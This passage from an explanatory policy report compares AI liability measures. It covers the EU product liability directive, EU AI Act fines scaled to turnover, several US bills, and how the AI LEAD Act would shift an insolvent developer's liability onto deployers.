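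Independent evaluators would report such dangers to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. The $1 billion threshold determines when the government may ask for that order. It doesn't limit what Anthropic would owe afterwards, so if a court held Anthropic liable for $10 billion of damage from a model, the threshold wouldn't reduce that amount.

### Europe's product liability rules and fines

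The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects. A victim must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court can presume the defect or the link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

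Under the directive, neither national law nor a contract may limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The 1985 directive that it replaces let a country cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million.

Even without a cap, a developer might owe much less than the total harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a factory's lost income during a blackout, though other national laws might. A manufacturer can also generally avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers would probably use this defence often, because their newest models can behave in ways that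 nobody has seen before.

The EU's AI Act imposes fines, which go to public authorities rather than to victims. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026. Anthropic's revenue was about $4 billion in 2025, so the 3% limit for a fine in 2026 would be about $120 million. A full year of revenue at its third-quarter pace would raise the limit to about $2 billion.

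A fine of that size gives a developer far more reason to follow the rules than California's $1 million penalty. But turnover is a poor measure of what a company can afford. OpenAI, which loses at least as much as it takes in, would have to pay a large fine with investors' money. The fine would also leave less money for any victims who later sued.

### Which measures consider whether the developer could pay?

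The table compares the main measures. Required cover doesn't appear in it because none of them is known to include any.

| Measure | Harm or conduct covered | Who pays | Cap or shield | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breaking disclosure and reporting rules | Developer, to the state | None on damages; penalties up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harms | Developer, if reckless or unqualified for the shield | Conditional shield | Stalled |
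| CLAIM Act | Harm by AI agents | Developer | None reported | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Developer or user | None reported | Not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act | Injury, property damage, financial loss and other harm | Developer, sometimes the user | None | Not enacted |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Catastrophic harm | Frontier developers | None reported | Model bill |
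| Ball's proposal | Misuse by others | Developer, if uncertified | Conditional shield | Proposal |
| EU product liability directive | Injury, private property damage and data loss | Manufacturer | Caps forbidden | Applies from December 9 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's rules | Developer, to public authorities | None on damages; fines scaled to turnover | In force, with some rules still to come |

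The AI LEAD Act deals most directly with a developer that can't pay. If insolvency keeps the developer out of the case, a court could make the business or person using the AI system (the deployer) pay everything the developer would have owed. A deployer that wasn't at fault could have the case against it dismissed only if the developer was in court and able to satisfy "any likely judgment".

Suppose a hospital group with $5 billion in assets used an insolvent developer's model, and the model caused $200 billion of harm. The group could owe the full $200 billion without having done anything wrong. It would go bankrupt, and the victims would collect at most another $5 billion. The bill would entitle the group to repayment from the developer, but an insolvent developer could repay little.

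This rule would give customers a reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before buying. It might also lead them to choose rich companies such as Google over start-ups. Courts would have to estimate the damages and the developer's resources early in a case, when both could be very uncertain. If a developer is in court but can pay only part of what it owes, the deployer would have to stay in the case, but the bill doesn't clearly make the deployer liable for the rest.

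The EU directive instead allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when the responsible companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without using public money. It doesn't require countries to create these schemes or developers to contribute to them. Both measures address who might pay after a developer has failed, but neither adjusts what the developer owes to what it can afford.
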